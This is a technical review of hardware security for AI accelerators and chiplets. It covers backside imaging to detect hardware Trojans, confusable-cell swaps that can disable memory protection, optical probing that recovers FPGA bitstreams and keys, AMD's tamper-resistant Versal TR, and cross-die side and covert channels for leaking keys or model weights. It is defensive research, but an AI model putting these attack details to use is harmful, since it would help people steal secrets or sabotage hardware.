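A die's transistors lie underneath its layers of wiring, on a thick slab of silicon. The blue team photographed the transistors from below so that they didn't have to strip off the wiring layer by layer. They milled away most of the slab, dissolved the rest with choline hydroxide and took thousands of overlapping pictures of the exposed underside. The vias, small metal plugs that connect the transistors to the wires above, appear as bright spots.

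Software stitched the pictures together and aligned the result with the design file. It had to flip the image, because the microscope imaged the chip from behind, and correct a slight trapezoidal distortion caused by small stitching errors. It then cut out a picture of every cell and labelled it with the cell type given in the file.

Where the design file showed filler cells, the program looked for vias, which filler should not have. For each type of working cell, it used one example from the chip as a reference and measured how closely the others resembled it. Because some types look much alike, the program then compared their via patterns alone.

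| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Computing time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

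Added cells were easy to find at every size, and replaced cells became difficult to find only at 28 nanometres. But the samples were small, and a method that caught only about 60 per cent of replaced cells would still find six out of six about one time in twenty.

Someone has to check each false alarm, but 517 among 3.4 million cells is manageable. Dirt caused 161 of them. According to innovations-report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023), a single hair or speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The team expects better results from a clean room and a microscope designed for chips.

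Most of the hours in the table are microscope time. At a plausible rental rate of $100 an hour, imaging the 40-nanometre chip would cost about $5,300, plus the wages of people who can prepare a die without ruining it.

### Cells that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues wanted to know why the 28-nanometre chip was harder to compare with its design file. A better microscope would solve the problem if the images were too poor, but might not if the cells themselves looked alike.

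To tell the two explanations apart, they lined up 50 examples of each cell type where possible and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed nearly all the noise. They then compared every pair of cell types with the same width but different functions, scoring similarity as the share of the two cells' vias that coincide. In one example, 12 of 16 vias match, so the score is 0.75.

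The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older libraries and 0.5 at 28 nanometres. Five pairs in the 28-nanometre library had identical via patterns, compared with one pair each at 90 and 40 nanometres and none at 65. Most of the near-identical pairs at 28 and 90 nanometres are opposites, with one cell giving a 1 where the other gives a 0. Some pairs with identical vias differ slightly in other ways, but perhaps too little to help an inspector.

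Such pairs could be dangerous. Dorschel and colleagues altered the layout of Ibex, an open-source processor core, and swapping two or three cells for their opposites was enough to disable the check that keeps ordinary programs out of protected memory. They did not manufacture the altered core. A tester would also discover the change as soon as a forbidden access succeeded. A version that stayed dormant until triggered would need many more swaps, giving an inspector more chances to find one.

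Their new detection method, which compares via positions, found all 24 replaced cells in the original experiment. At 28 nanometres, it cut false alarms for replaced cells from 343 to 91. At 65 nanometres, it raised more than 5,000 false alarms because it counted bright flecks in the images as vias. Dorschel and colleagues therefore suggest using the old and new methods together. Neither method can reliably detect a swap between cells that look identical.

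Designers can avoid the problem by telling their layout software not to use the confusable cells. At 28 nanometres, this ruled out nine cell types and increased the test design's area by 0.013 per cent and its power use by 0.022 per cent. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer resemble anything in the design. The increases are so small that there is little reason not to ban the cells, although it is too late to do so for chips already in production.

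Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to become even harder to tell apart in newer technologies. They may be right, but their evidence is a single library at 28 nanometres. The average score hardly changed across the three older libraries, and the 40-nanometre library had the fewest pairs of very similar cells.

### What a matching picture proves

A match shows only that the foundry built what the design file describes. If the file already contains a Trojan, perhaps inside a licensed block, the chip will still match. Puschner and colleagues assume the design is clean and focus on tampering during manufacturing and transport. That is a large assumption for a company buying chiplets, which usually doesn't have the design file anyway.

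The experiment suggests a partial solution to the problem of the missing design file. The design files in the team's public dataset, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, give only each cell's outline and an anonymous label for its type. The reference pictures come from the chip itself. A chiplet supplier could therefore give an inspector a similar file without revealing the wiring. The inspector could then catch a foundry that had altered the supplier's die, but not a dishonest supplier. The method would also be weak for cell types that occur only once or twice on a chip, because the inspector would have few examples to compare.

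*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) proposes combining open-source hardware with imaging so that users would not have to trust the manufacturer. However, the leading makers of AI accelerators seem very unlikely to publish their designs.

The pictures also show only one layer. A modern die has a dozen or more layers of wiring above its transistors, and an attacker who changed only the wires would leave every cell in its place. To check the wiring, inspectors must strip the layers one at a time, photograph each and reconstruct the connections. This multiplies the work, and a mistake in removing one layer can ruin the next.

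An attacker who controls the manufacturing process could change the doping, the traces of other elements that determine how silicon conducts, without altering any shapes. Some electron microscope techniques can make doping visible, but Dorschel and colleagues think that applying them evenly across a whole die would be expensive and difficult. Memory arrays and analogue circuits would need separate checks, since the experiment covered only standard cells.

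### Bigger dies, stacks and interposers

The test chips were tiny. At 28 nanometres, imaging took about 37 hours per square millimetre, so a die of 800 square millimetres, close to the largest a lithography machine can print, would take one microscope 3.4 years. At the rate seen in the experiment, the inspection would also produce about 300,000 false alarms. Every die from an altered mask carries the same change, so 30 microscopes could each image a different part of the design on a separate copy of the die and finish in about six weeks. A large chip company or a government could afford that, but most buyers could not.

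This estimate is rough because imaging time depends heavily on the settings. For a chip 1.5 millimetres square, the University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) lists times from a few minutes to almost 31 days. Faster microscopes would help, but smaller transistors need finer pictures, and halving the pixel size quadruples the number of pixels. Some of the newest processes, such as Intel's 18A, also run power wires across the back of the die, so an inspector would have to remove the wires to see the transistors.

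In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams with 23 designers in total hardened layouts for a 7-nanometre process against three attackers, and even highly optimised layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses. This gives little support for the idea that designers can make inspection unnecessary by leaving an attacker no room in the layout.

Packaging also makes inspection harder. Logic dies in a CoWoS package normally lie face down, so an inspector can reach their backs after removing the lid. The base die of an HBM stack sits beneath all the memory dies, so the inspector would have to grind through them or separate dies only tens of micrometres thick. Hybrid-bonded dies do not separate cleanly. Inspecting the dies before stacking is much easier, but it can't rule out a later swap.

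A passive interposer has no cells to compare with the design file, so an inspector has to check its wires. The wires in TSMC's polymer interposers are wide enough to see with an optical microscope after taking the package apart.

### Could X-rays replace the electron microscope?

X-ray ptychography can show transistors and wiring together in three dimensions. In *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography*, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2024) imaged part of a commercial 7-nanometre chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres, fine enough to study individual transistors. Their main obstacle had been a slight wobble in the synchrotron's beam. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* (2024) explains that they corrected for this by taking many short exposures at each spot, sorting them by the beam's actual position and adding up the ones that matched.

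Preparing the sample, however, destroyed the chip. EPFL's *X-ray world record* reports that the researchers used an ion beam to cut out a piece less than 5 micrometres wide. *LamNI* describes a laminography instrument that can cover an area 12 millimetres square by stitching scans together. In an earlier demonstration on a 16-nanometre chip, the same technique reached a resolution of 18.9 nanometres over an area about 50 micrometres square. Covering the instrument's full area would take about 59,000 areas of that size.

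Speed is the bigger problem. Aidukas and colleagues recorded 14,000 resolution elements per second. If each is a cube 4 nanometres across, a piece of chip 1 millimetre square and 5 micrometres thick would take nearly 180 years. With 20-nanometre cubes, it would take about 17 months. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* describes another synchrotron experiment, in which scanning a piece of 16-nanometre circuit measuring 25 by 93 micrometres took 12.5 hours. The first step of the reconstruction then took 362 hours on eight graphics processors. The work aimed to speed up imaging with a neural network trained on pictures of circuits, but a network that has learned what circuits normally look like might smooth over the abnormality a security inspector is looking for.

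A year later, Aidukas and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, acknowledged that such methods are still too slow for large-scale chip inspection. They plan to use the regular way chips are built up to collect data faster. This would also lower the X-ray dose, reducing the risk of radiation damage, which may make a chip unfit for sale even if the scan leaves it in one piece.

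Laboratory machines do not need a synchrotron, but their images are much less sharp. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, reached a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres on a 130-nanometre chip. They scanned about 1,200 cubic micrometres in ten hours, and their analysis suggests that two hours would have been enough. The same region had taken 240 hours with an older detector. They first had to thin the chip to about 12 micrometres and coat it with platinum, so this method also destroys the chip. They write that the industry still has no great option for fast, non-destructive, in-house imaging below 500 nanometres.

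### How many chips to destroy

If a fraction p of a large batch is altered and the buyer inspects n random parts perfectly, the chance of finding at least one altered part is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Altered parts | Samples destroyed | Chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 300 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 95% |

If a fraction p of the accelerators has been altered, a buyer needs about 3/p samples for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered unit. That means 300 samples if 1 per cent are altered and 30,000 if 0.01 per cent are. At $30,000 per accelerator, those samples would cost $9 million and $900 million respectively, excluding the cost of microscopy.

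Imperfect inspection lowers these odds. If an inspector recognises an altered part only half the time, and the misses are independent, inspecting 300 samples has a 78 per cent chance of detecting an alteration present in 1 per cent of parts, rather than 95 per cent. When an attacker has swapped two cells that look identical, every inspection fails for the same reason, and more samples don't help.

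A supplier who chooses the samples for inspection can choose clean ones, and inspecting parts taken before final assembly cannot detect changes made afterwards. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes, suggests using a public source of random numbers to choose the chips and including some deliberately altered ones to catch lazy inspectors. Once a chip is partly dissolved, it can no longer use its secret key to show which chip it was, and the participants did not settle how an inspector could then prove a finding.

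Sampling should deter a foundry, or anyone who tampers with a design file on its way there, from making changes that inspectors can see. One sample can be enough to expose an altered mask. But a mask for smaller dies often holds several copies of the die, and an attacker might alter only one. If one copy in ten is altered, 30 samples have a 96 per cent chance of including a chip made from it. The evidence also stays in every altered chip sold, so a customer could find it years later, and a leading foundry would be risking its whole business.

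Sampling is much less likely to catch an assembler or courier who tampers with only a few selected accelerators. It also gives no protection against a chiplet supplier whose own design contains the Trojan, or an owner who modifies a chip after delivery. To catch someone who targets a few particular packages, a buyer needs a way to inspect those packages without destroying them.

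## Reading a chip through its back and between its dies

Puschner and colleagues photographed the transistors of their chips from the back and destroyed the chips in the process. Someone who wants to steal a secret from a chip can also attack it from the back, but has to keep it working. AMD has published several notices about such attacks on its programmable chips, and in November 2026 it announced a package designed to stop them.

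### Links that AMD treated as internal

These chips are field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs). An FPGA leaves the factory without a fixed function, and the customer turns it into a particular circuit by loading a configuration file, or bitstream. The file is usually stored in a separate memory chip, where anyone with physical access to the equipment could copy it. To prevent this, customers can encrypt the file, and the FPGA decrypts it with a key stored inside the FPGA.

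In July 2025, AMD disclosed a way around this protection in FPGAs that have several dies on an interposer. According to AMD's *Design Advisory for 7 Series, UltraScale/UltraScale+ Stacked Silicon Interconnect (SSIT) Devices* (2025), someone who takes the package apart and reaches the microbumps between the dies can read back the configuration unencrypted. This is possible because the device treats the links between its dies as an internal interface rather than an external one.

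Engineers use readback to check that a configuration has loaded correctly. Once an FPGA has loaded an encrypted bitstream, it normally blocks readback requests on its external pins. It presumably allowed requests from a neighbouring die because that die was part of the same chip.

The designers' view is understandable, because a customer uses one of these FPGAs as if it were a single large die, and the links between the dies are only a few millimetres long. There are also many links to protect. The VU9P, an FPGA with three dies, has 17,280 wires between each pair of neighbouring dies, according to *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques* (Deric, Mitard and colleagues, 2024). Encrypting all that traffic would use more power and add delay, and interposers are attractive mainly because they keep both low.

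Nobody seems to have published the attack, so its difficulty is hard to judge. The attacker has to separate dies whose bumps are tens of micrometres apart, then supply at least one die with power and signals. If the decryption key is in battery-backed memory, that memory must stay powered throughout. AMD believes its mitigation protects against the problem. The company can't rewire chips it has already sold, so the mitigation presumably changes how customers prepare or load their bitstreams, which would leave existing equipment exposed until someone updates it.

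All the dies in these FPGAs come from AMD. The same assumption would be more dangerous in a package with chiplets from several suppliers, because a die on the links could be malicious.

A year earlier, AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale 3D ICs and UltraScale+ 3D ICs* (2024) had warned of another problem with the company's multi-die chips. AMD's design software sometimes encrypted their bitstreams with insecure settings. An adversary with such a bitstream could forge others that the chip would accept as authentic, and could sometimes decrypt all or part of the original.

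The 2025 notice does not list AMD's newer Versal chips, although some of them also have several dies. The VP1902, which AMD (2023) presented as the world's largest chip of its type, has four dies. AMD also seems less willing now to treat the inside of a package as private. ServeTheHome, a website about server hardware, reports from the Hot Chips 2026 conference that a forthcoming Versal design has memory inside the package whose contents are always encrypted.

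### Why the back of a chip is exposed

Silicon looks like a dark metal, but it is transparent to some infrared light. To be absorbed, a photon normally needs enough energy to free an electron in the silicon, about 1.1 electronvolts. A photon's energy depends on its wavelength:

energy in electronvolts ≈ 1.24 / wavelength in micrometres

Green light, at about 0.5 micrometres, has about 2.5 electronvolts per photon, so silicon absorbs it. Infrared light at 1.3 micrometres has only 0.95, so most of it passes through.

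Most high-performance dies lie face down, an arrangement called flip-chip, with the bare back of the silicon towards the heat sink. Wiring hides the transistors from the front, but only silicon covers them from the back. Mosavirik and Tajik explain in *BackMon* that attackers once had to polish the silicon first, but with flip-chip packages and longer-wavelength lasers they often need only remove the heat sink.

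An attacker can read a chip from the back in several ways. Transistors glow faintly as they switch, so an attacker with a sensitive camera can map which parts of the chip are busy. To read data, the attacker focuses infrared light on one transistor and measures the reflection. The charge in the transistor slightly changes how much light comes back, so the brightness varies with the voltage. Failure-analysis laboratories, which look for faults in chips, rent out the equipment.

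The change in brightness is so small that a single measurement is mostly noise. The attacker has to make the chip repeat the same operation, often by restarting it, and average the measurements. Random noise falls with the square root of the number of repetitions, so 100 repetitions reduce it tenfold. Data that crosses a wire only once is therefore much harder to steal than data that crosses it every time the chip starts.

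### What AMD concedes and what it excludes

AMD's *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (February 2026) acknowledges that an attacker using these methods could recover the configuration from an encrypted bitstream. Radiation occasionally flips a bit in an FPGA's configuration memory, so the chip can keep rereading the memory and checking it against a checksum. The attack exploits this safety feature, because the repeated reads let an attacker collect the many measurements they need to average.

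In *Leakback CRC*, Seifert, Paar and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one AMD credits, describe an attack on the same safety feature. They reconstructed the full netlist, a list of a circuit's components and the connections between them. They could not recover data that changes while the circuit runs, because the safety feature doesn't check it. An attacker could therefore use the method to steal a design, or a key written into it, but not to read the data the design is processing.

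An FPGA can reconfigure part of itself while it runs by loading a partial bitstream, and some customers build their own circuits to decrypt these bitstreams. The decrypted data then has to cross an internal port. AMD's September notice, *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* (2026), reports that Antonio Saavedra, who also worked on *Leakback CRC*, showed that an attacker could read data at this port too. He tested one 7 Series model, and AMD believes that the rest of the series and the related Zynq-7000 chips are also exposed in principle.

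AMD does not dispute either finding, but it places both outside the 7 Series threat model, the set of attacks the chips were designed to resist. It tells customers to keep their equipment physically secure and to treat possession of the chip as "out-of-scope" for its confidentiality promises. It suggests that customers at higher risk consider protective enclosures or resin coatings. The February notice is only a "security brief", and AMD's *Security is a Priority* explains that issuing one doesn't necessarily mean AMD accepts that its products are affected.

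A manufacturer can reasonably say that an older chip can't withstand a well-equipped laboratory. But customers encrypt bitstreams largely because they expect others to get hold of the equipment, such as a competitor who buys it. AMD has therefore excluded much of what these customers use encryption to prevent. Its position is also not entirely consistent, since it offered a mitigation for the July 2025 attack, which requires the attacker to dismantle the package. Perhaps that problem was easier to fix.

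Attackers can also use the secrets they read to tamper with a device. In *An End-to-End Bitstream Tamper Attack Against Flip-Chip FPGAs*, Rahman, Farahmandi and Tehranipoor (2021) used failure-analysis equipment to read an FPGA's encryption keys and then altered its bitstream. The altered bitstream amounts to a Trojan that leaves the silicon unchanged, so comparing the die with its design file would not reveal it.

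### Links between chiplets are easier to read

Deric and colleagues asked whether splitting a chip into several dies makes optical probing easier. They removed the lid and heat sink from a VU9P, whose dies use 16-nanometre technology, and examined it with a commercial failure-analysis microscope. They compared the transistors that drive the wires between dies with ordinary registers, small circuits that each store one bit.

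The drivers were much easier to find and read than the ordinary registers. A driver has to push a signal through a microbump and several millimetres of wire, so its transistors must be large. In the images, the drivers appeared as big, separate spots, while each spot among the registers represented two registers. Finding the first targets on an unfamiliar chip took a couple of hours, but the researchers could then recognise columns of drivers by eye within minutes. The drivers' signals were also visibly cleaner than the registers' after the same number of repetitions.

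Attackers probably gain a greater advantage in newer chips by reading the drivers between dies instead of other circuits. With the researchers' strongest lens, infrared light can't separate details much smaller than about 0.75 micrometres, and a spot that size covers many transistors in the latest processes. Drivers can't shrink as fast as other circuits while they have to push current through the same bumps and wires. Hybrid bonding might help the defender, because its connections are so short that they need much smaller drivers.

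The experiment is limited as evidence about AI accelerators. The researchers could program the FPGA, so they placed circuits on it to serve as landmarks and read regular test signals they had put on the wires, rather than a secret. They argue that an attacker could find the same structures in a chip with fixed circuits by feeding it known inputs. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The attacker would also have to cool the chip. Without its heat sink, the VU9P ran almost 40 °C hotter even when idle, and a large accelerator produces far more heat.

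Encryption keys would be a much better target than a model's weights. The twelve memory stacks of an MI455X have 24,576 data wires in total. Even if an attacker needed only ten minutes for each wire, reading them one at a time would take nearly six months. A key may be only 256 bits long, and an attacker who has it may not need to probe anything else.

### Why sensors struggle to notice the light

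Deric and colleagues also tried to detect the probing from inside the chip. Light at 1.3 micrometres doesn't disturb the circuit electrically, but it warms the spot it hits, and signals travel slightly more slowly through a warmer transistor. They measured the delay of a probed wire and subtracted that of a distant wire to cancel out changes in the whole chip's temperature.

At full laser power, the delay rose by 0.792 picoseconds, and a second type of sensor also registered a change. But the rise took about a second, and ordinary activity in nearby circuits could warm the wire similarly. The attacker can also turn the laser down. The increase in delay was roughly proportional to power, so a quarter of the power would raise it by only about 0.2 picoseconds.

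They suggest making the stolen data useless instead. The sending die would combine its data with a stream of random bits, and the receiving die would use the same stream to recover the data. Because the random bits differ every time, restarting the chip would no longer repeat the same signal on the wire, and averaging would produce nothing useful. The random stream also has to cross between the dies, but it needs only a few wires, which the designer could fit with sensors. This is weaker than proper encryption, since many data wires would share one random stream, but it is much cheaper. It protects only the links, so an attacker could still try to read the data inside either die.

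Mosavirik and Tajik try to detect the attacker earlier, when the heat sink comes off. A heat sink usually has no electrical connection to the chip, but it affects the electromagnetic fields around the package and therefore the power supply's impedance (its resistance to currents at different frequencies). They programmed a 16-nanometre AMD chip to measure this impedance and found that it could detect the removal of cooling parts. The chip could then erase its keys. The method needs no new hardware on an FPGA, but it works only while the chip has power. The owner must also first record the chip's normal impedance at various temperatures in a safe place.

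### A second die as a shield

An opaque coating on the back of the die would block the light, but Mosavirik and Tajik point out that an attacker can remove a passive layer without consequences. The chip has to detect the layer's removal. When they wrote, no such protection for the back of a chip was commercially available.

AMD plans to sell three chips protected by a second die full of sensors, which is bonded over the entire back of the main die. Its announcement of 12 November 2026, which appears in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, calls the chips Versal TR, for "tamper-resistant". They combine ordinary processor cores, programmable logic and circuits for AI calculations. If someone removes the protective die or tampers with it, the chip will not boot.

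The announcement doesn't explain how the sensors work, but a patent application gives a likely outline. *TAMPER SENSOR FOR 3-DIMENSIONAL DIE STACK* (2025) describes a top die covered with an array of small memory circuits. The bottom die sends a known pattern of bits up through TSVs, along the rows and columns of the array and back down, then checks whether the pattern has changed. If someone has drilled through a memory circuit, the pattern comes out wrong from that point on. Sending patterns in opposite directions helps locate the damage, and duplicate circuits reduce false alarms. The check can run at each restart or during normal operation.

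The applicant on the Chinese version of the application, *Tamper sensor for 3-dimensional die stacking* (Lebuff, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), is Xilinx, the FPGA company that AMD bought in 2022. The application cites laser and ion-beam attacks through the back of the chip as the reason for the invention. The finished product may work differently from the design it describes.

Microchip's *Anti-tamper Mesh* describes a network of wires in a rival's FPGA that sets off an alarm if someone cuts or shorts them. The mesh protects only the system controller and a cryptographic processor, which is less ambitious than covering the whole die. Such meshes normally sit in the metal layers on the front of a die, so they would not stop light coming from the back.

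AMD expects to provide samples in the second half of 2027 and start production in the first half of 2028. Until then, outside researchers have no chips on which to test AMD's claims. Once the chips arrive, testing should be fairly easy to arrange, because each has a standard version with the same footprint and researchers can attack both.

### What the shield leaves open

The design should make drilling or cutting through the back much harder. It is less clear that it would stop light. The silicon in the protective die is as transparent to infrared as any other silicon, and a 1.3-micrometre beam would not damage the memory circuits in the patent application or change their bits. The die's metal wiring would have to block the beam, leaving no gaps an attacker could use, and the sensors would have to stop anyone from removing the die. AMD calls the die a shield, so it has presumably thought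 of this, but it has published no measurements.

An attacker might also replace the protective die with a circuit that gives the expected answers. If every chip checks for the same pattern, the attacker could learn it from one chip and imitate it on another. A secret unique to each pair of dies would make this much harder, but the announcement does not mention one.

A check at boot can't detect an attack on a chip that is already running. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* describes one such attack, in which a very fast drop in supply voltage can stop all switching while the registers keep their contents. The chip freezes before it can erase its secrets, which gives the attacker unlimited time to extract them. A protective die frozen this way could not report damage either. AMD confirmed the problem for two 7 Series families and in December 2025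 was still investigating others, including Versal. The researchers who found it also tested a fix, which combines a stopped-clock detector with a reset that does not need the clock. Versal TR will have an additional detector for sudden voltage changes, including changes on two supply lines at once, but AMD has not published its reaction time.

Even a perfect seal cannot reveal tampering that happened before AMD applied it. If the foundry added a Trojan to the main die, or someone swapped the die before bonding, the sensors would protect the altered part just as they would a genuine one. The shield could even make inspection harder, because an inspector would have to remove it to see the transistors from behind. As with interposers, inspecting the dies beforehand helps only if the buyer trusts the assembler. The shield also does not stop data from leaking between dies inside the package.

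### Could it protect a large AI accelerator?

Versal TR has modest computing power by data-centre standards. It can perform up to 369 trillion operations a second on 8-bit integers, while Nvidia's H100 accelerator from 2022 can perform nearly 2,000 trillion. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) lists the Versal chip's markets as defence, critical infrastructure, data centre networking and financial technology.

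Heat is the most obvious obstacle to scaling it up, because the protective die sits between the processor and its cooler. If a die gives off 1,000 watts over 800 square millimetres, an extra 50 micrometres of silicon would warm it by only about half a degree. The bond and wiring layers conduct heat far less well because they contain a lot of insulating material. If they are 10 micrometres thick and conduct a hundredth as well as silicon, they would add about 10 °C. A designer could probably cope with that by lowering the speed, improving the cooling or accepting a shorter life. AMD met the same problem when it stacked extra cache on top of the cores in its desktop processors, and in 2024 it moved the cache underneath so that the cores could sit closer to the cooler.

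An accelerator also has many dies to cover. In the MI455X, sensors on the backs of the compute dies would not protect the memory or the interposer. False alarms would also matter more. If one chip in 10,000 wrongly refused to boot, restarting a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would disable about ten of them. An enclosure around the whole package would cover all the dies, but it has other problems.

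A manufacturer could instead put the keys and security functions on one small die, which produces little heat, and shield only that die. This would help protect the key that an accelerator uses to prove its identity. It would protect the model's weights less, because the compute dies have to decrypt the weights before using them, and an attacker could still probe those dies from the back.

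## One chiplet recovering a secret from another

A malicious chiplet could also steal a secret from inside the package by picking up its neighbour's electrical activity. In *Spying Across Chiplets*, Di Natale, Rabache and colleagues (2026) recovered a small secret key this way in simulation.

The attacker in the study controls a communication chiplet, which exchanges data with the outside world through an antenna or similar contactless structure. The attacker may have supplied the chiplet or taken it over later by changing its firmware. The chiplet only measures the signals that reach it and sends its neighbour no malicious messages. It needs a converter to digitise the signals and a way to store or transmit them, and most radio chips have both. The neighbour must also repeat the same operation many times on data the attacker knows.

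### Guessing a key one byte at a time

A digital circuit draws extra current when its bits change, so the current depends slightly on the data. Differential power analysis, published in 1999, uses this dependence to test guesses about a key.

Di Natale and colleagues applied it to a small piece of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher. Their circuit combines an 8-bit input x with an 8-bit key k by an exclusive-or (⊕), which gives a 1 wherever their bits differ. It then looks up the result in the AES substitution table S, which replaces each byte with another. They simulated the circuit in 130-nanometre technology and recorded the supply current, called a trace, for each of the 256 inputs.

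For every possible key k*, the attacker predicts how the current should vary:

predicted activity = number of 1s in S(x ⊕ k*)

For input 0, for example, a guess of 82 gives an output with no 1s, and a guess of 125 gives an output with eight. The attacker sorts the traces by the predicted number of 1s and checks whether the current at each moment follows that number. The correct guess sorts the traces by a value the circuit computed, so a clear pattern appears when the output changes. The table scrambles its inputs so thoroughly that a guess with even one wrong bit sorts the traces almost at random.

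An AES-128 key has 16 bytes, and the attacker can test each one separately, which takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of 2¹²⁸. The simulated circuit handles only one byte, but a complete AES circuit often processes several bytes at once, and the current from the other bytes acts as noise.

### From the supply wire to the neighbour

The researchers first attacked the simulated supply current directly. The correct key stood out with only 256 traces, which confirmed that the circuit leaked enough information.

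They then modelled the electromagnetic coupling between two chiplets that face each other across 20 micrometres of air. The first chiplet has a supply wire 1 millimetre long and 20 micrometres wide. They tried two kinds of probe on the second. One is a metal plate 50 micrometres square, which couples capacitively because a changing voltage on the supply wire pushes charge on and off the plate. The other is a wire 1 millimetre long that runs parallel to the supply wire. It also couples inductively, because the changing current in the supply wire creates a magnetic field that induces a voltage in the probe. The researchers fed the supply current from the first stage into this model and calculated the signal that would reach a receiver on the second chiplet.

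Finally, they repeated the power analysis on the received signal. With the plate, the signal followed the rate of change of the original current, and the key was hard to find. Taking a running sum of the samples roughly restored the original shape, and the correct key again gave the highest peak. With the parallel wire, the distortion was more complicated, and they did not try to correct it. The correct key stood out only at the very end of the recording, when the output of the substitution table switched. An attacker who did not know when this happened could easily mistake an earlier peak for the correct one.

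### What a test on real silicon would have to show

Di Natale and colleagues simulated both the circuit and the coupling. They acknowledge that their layers of material do not match a real manufacturing process, and that they simplified the supply wiring and the probes. They also left out decoupling capacitors, which smooth the supply voltage in real chips. They advise caution about the strength and quality of the received signal, and write that their results prove only that some leakage is possible. Their conclusion that the study "confirms the practicality" of the attack overstates these results.

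By a rough estimate, the signal could be much weaker than the receiver's thermal noise. The plate and the part of the supply wire beneath it have a capacitance of about 0.4 femtofarads, ignoring the fields at the edges. If the supply voltage changed by 10 millivolts in a tenth of a nanosecond, the signal at the model's 50-ohm receiver would be about 2 microvolts. With a bandwidth of 10 gigahertz, such a receiver has about 90 microvolts of thermal noise. The attacker would have to average some 1,700 repetitions to bring the noise down to the size of the signal, and the secret affects only part of that signal. A receiver with a higher input impedance would pick up more.

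The modelled layout also resembles two dies stacked face to face. In a CoWoS package, the processor and memory sit side by side, so the coupling between them would probably be weaker. A real antenna usually feeds a receiver tuned to a narrow frequency band, which could filter out much of the signal the attacker needs.

Real chips have leaked keys in similar ways, but usually through a shared power supply. In the closest precedent, *Remote Inter-Chip Power Analysis Side-Channel Attacks at Board-Level* (2018), Schellenberg, Gnad and colleagues reprogrammed an FPGA to sense voltage and successfully attacked encryption on another chip on the same circuit board. In *Are Cloud FPGAs Really Vulnerable to Power Analysis Attacks?*, Glamočanin, Coulon and colleagues used a sensor to attack a complete AES circuit on the same FPGA in Amazon's cloud, and recovered the whole key with 500,000 traces. When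 they restarted the machine and repeated the experiment 30 times, they recovered it in only 42 per cent of attempts, even though a signal from the AES circuit started the sensor's recording.

A communication chiplet would have to use its own converter instead of laboratory equipment, which can make the attack much harder. *On-Device Power Analysis Across Hardware* describes an attack that used a microcontroller's built-in converter and needed 160 million traces.

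A convincing test would therefore have to use the communication chiplet's own antenna and converter, in a real package, to recover a complete key from a full encryption circuit. The victim would have to keep its normal capacitors and have its other circuits running. The researchers would have to report how many traces they needed and whether they could find the right moment without a signal from the victim. They should also test several packages, because the cloud results varied so much.

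### Heat and deliberate signals

Heat can also leak information, and an attacker may be able to measure it with the temperature sensors already built into processors. In *On Mitigation of Side-Channel Attacks in 3D ICs*, Knechtel and Sinanoglu (2017) simulated stacks of two dies and measured how closely the temperature across each die followed its power use. Heat flows slowly and blurs neighbouring circuits together, so it can't reveal the individual steps of an encryption. They therefore assumed a strong attacker, who can choose the inputs, read every sensor and wait for the temperature to settle. They describe, but did not carry out, an attack on a chip that starts decrypting only after it receives the right password. Decryption would warm the chip differently from a failed check, so the attacker could tell when a guess was right.

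Leaks are much easier to use when someone sends the information on purpose. In a covert channel, a malicious program or circuit that can read a secret transmits it by changing something a receiver can measure, for example by alternating between heavy and light work. *Thermal Covert Channels on Multi-core Platforms*, by Masti, Rai and colleagues, showed this with heat on ordinary multicore processors, and González-Gómez, Cordero-Zuñiga and colleagues later did it with a graphics processor.

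Stacking makes heat channels faster because the dies readily warm each other. Miketic, Dhananjay and Salman (2023) report in *Covert Channel Communication as an Emerging Security Threat in 2.5D/3D Integrated Systems* that models of stacked processors reached 200 bits per second with an error rate below 1 per cent. The channel still worked with another layer between the sender and the receiver.

Power works far better. In *Reading Between the Dies*, Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer demonstrated this between dies on an interposer, using the three-die VU9P FPGA. On one die, they turned thousands of ring oscillators (small loops of logic that flip continuously) on and off. Running them slightly lowered the shared supply voltage, which slowed similar oscillators on another die that served as the receiver. The method worked on all five FPGAs they tested, four of them in the Amazon and Huawei clouds.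 Their fastest version used 16,000 oscillators on a laboratory board and was 97.6 per cent accurate.

The table compares how long these channels would take to send a 256-bit key and 432 gigabytes of model weights, enough to fill the memory of an MI455X. The times don't include error correction.

| Channel | Bits per second | 256-bit key | 432 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, between dies, laboratory board | 4,600,000 | 0.06 milliseconds | 9 days |
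| Power, between dies, Amazon cloud | 488,000 | 0.5 milliseconds | 82 days |
| Heat, between stacked layers (modelled) | 200 | 1.3 seconds | 550 years |
| Heat, between programs taking turns on one core | 12.5 | 20 seconds | 8,800 years |

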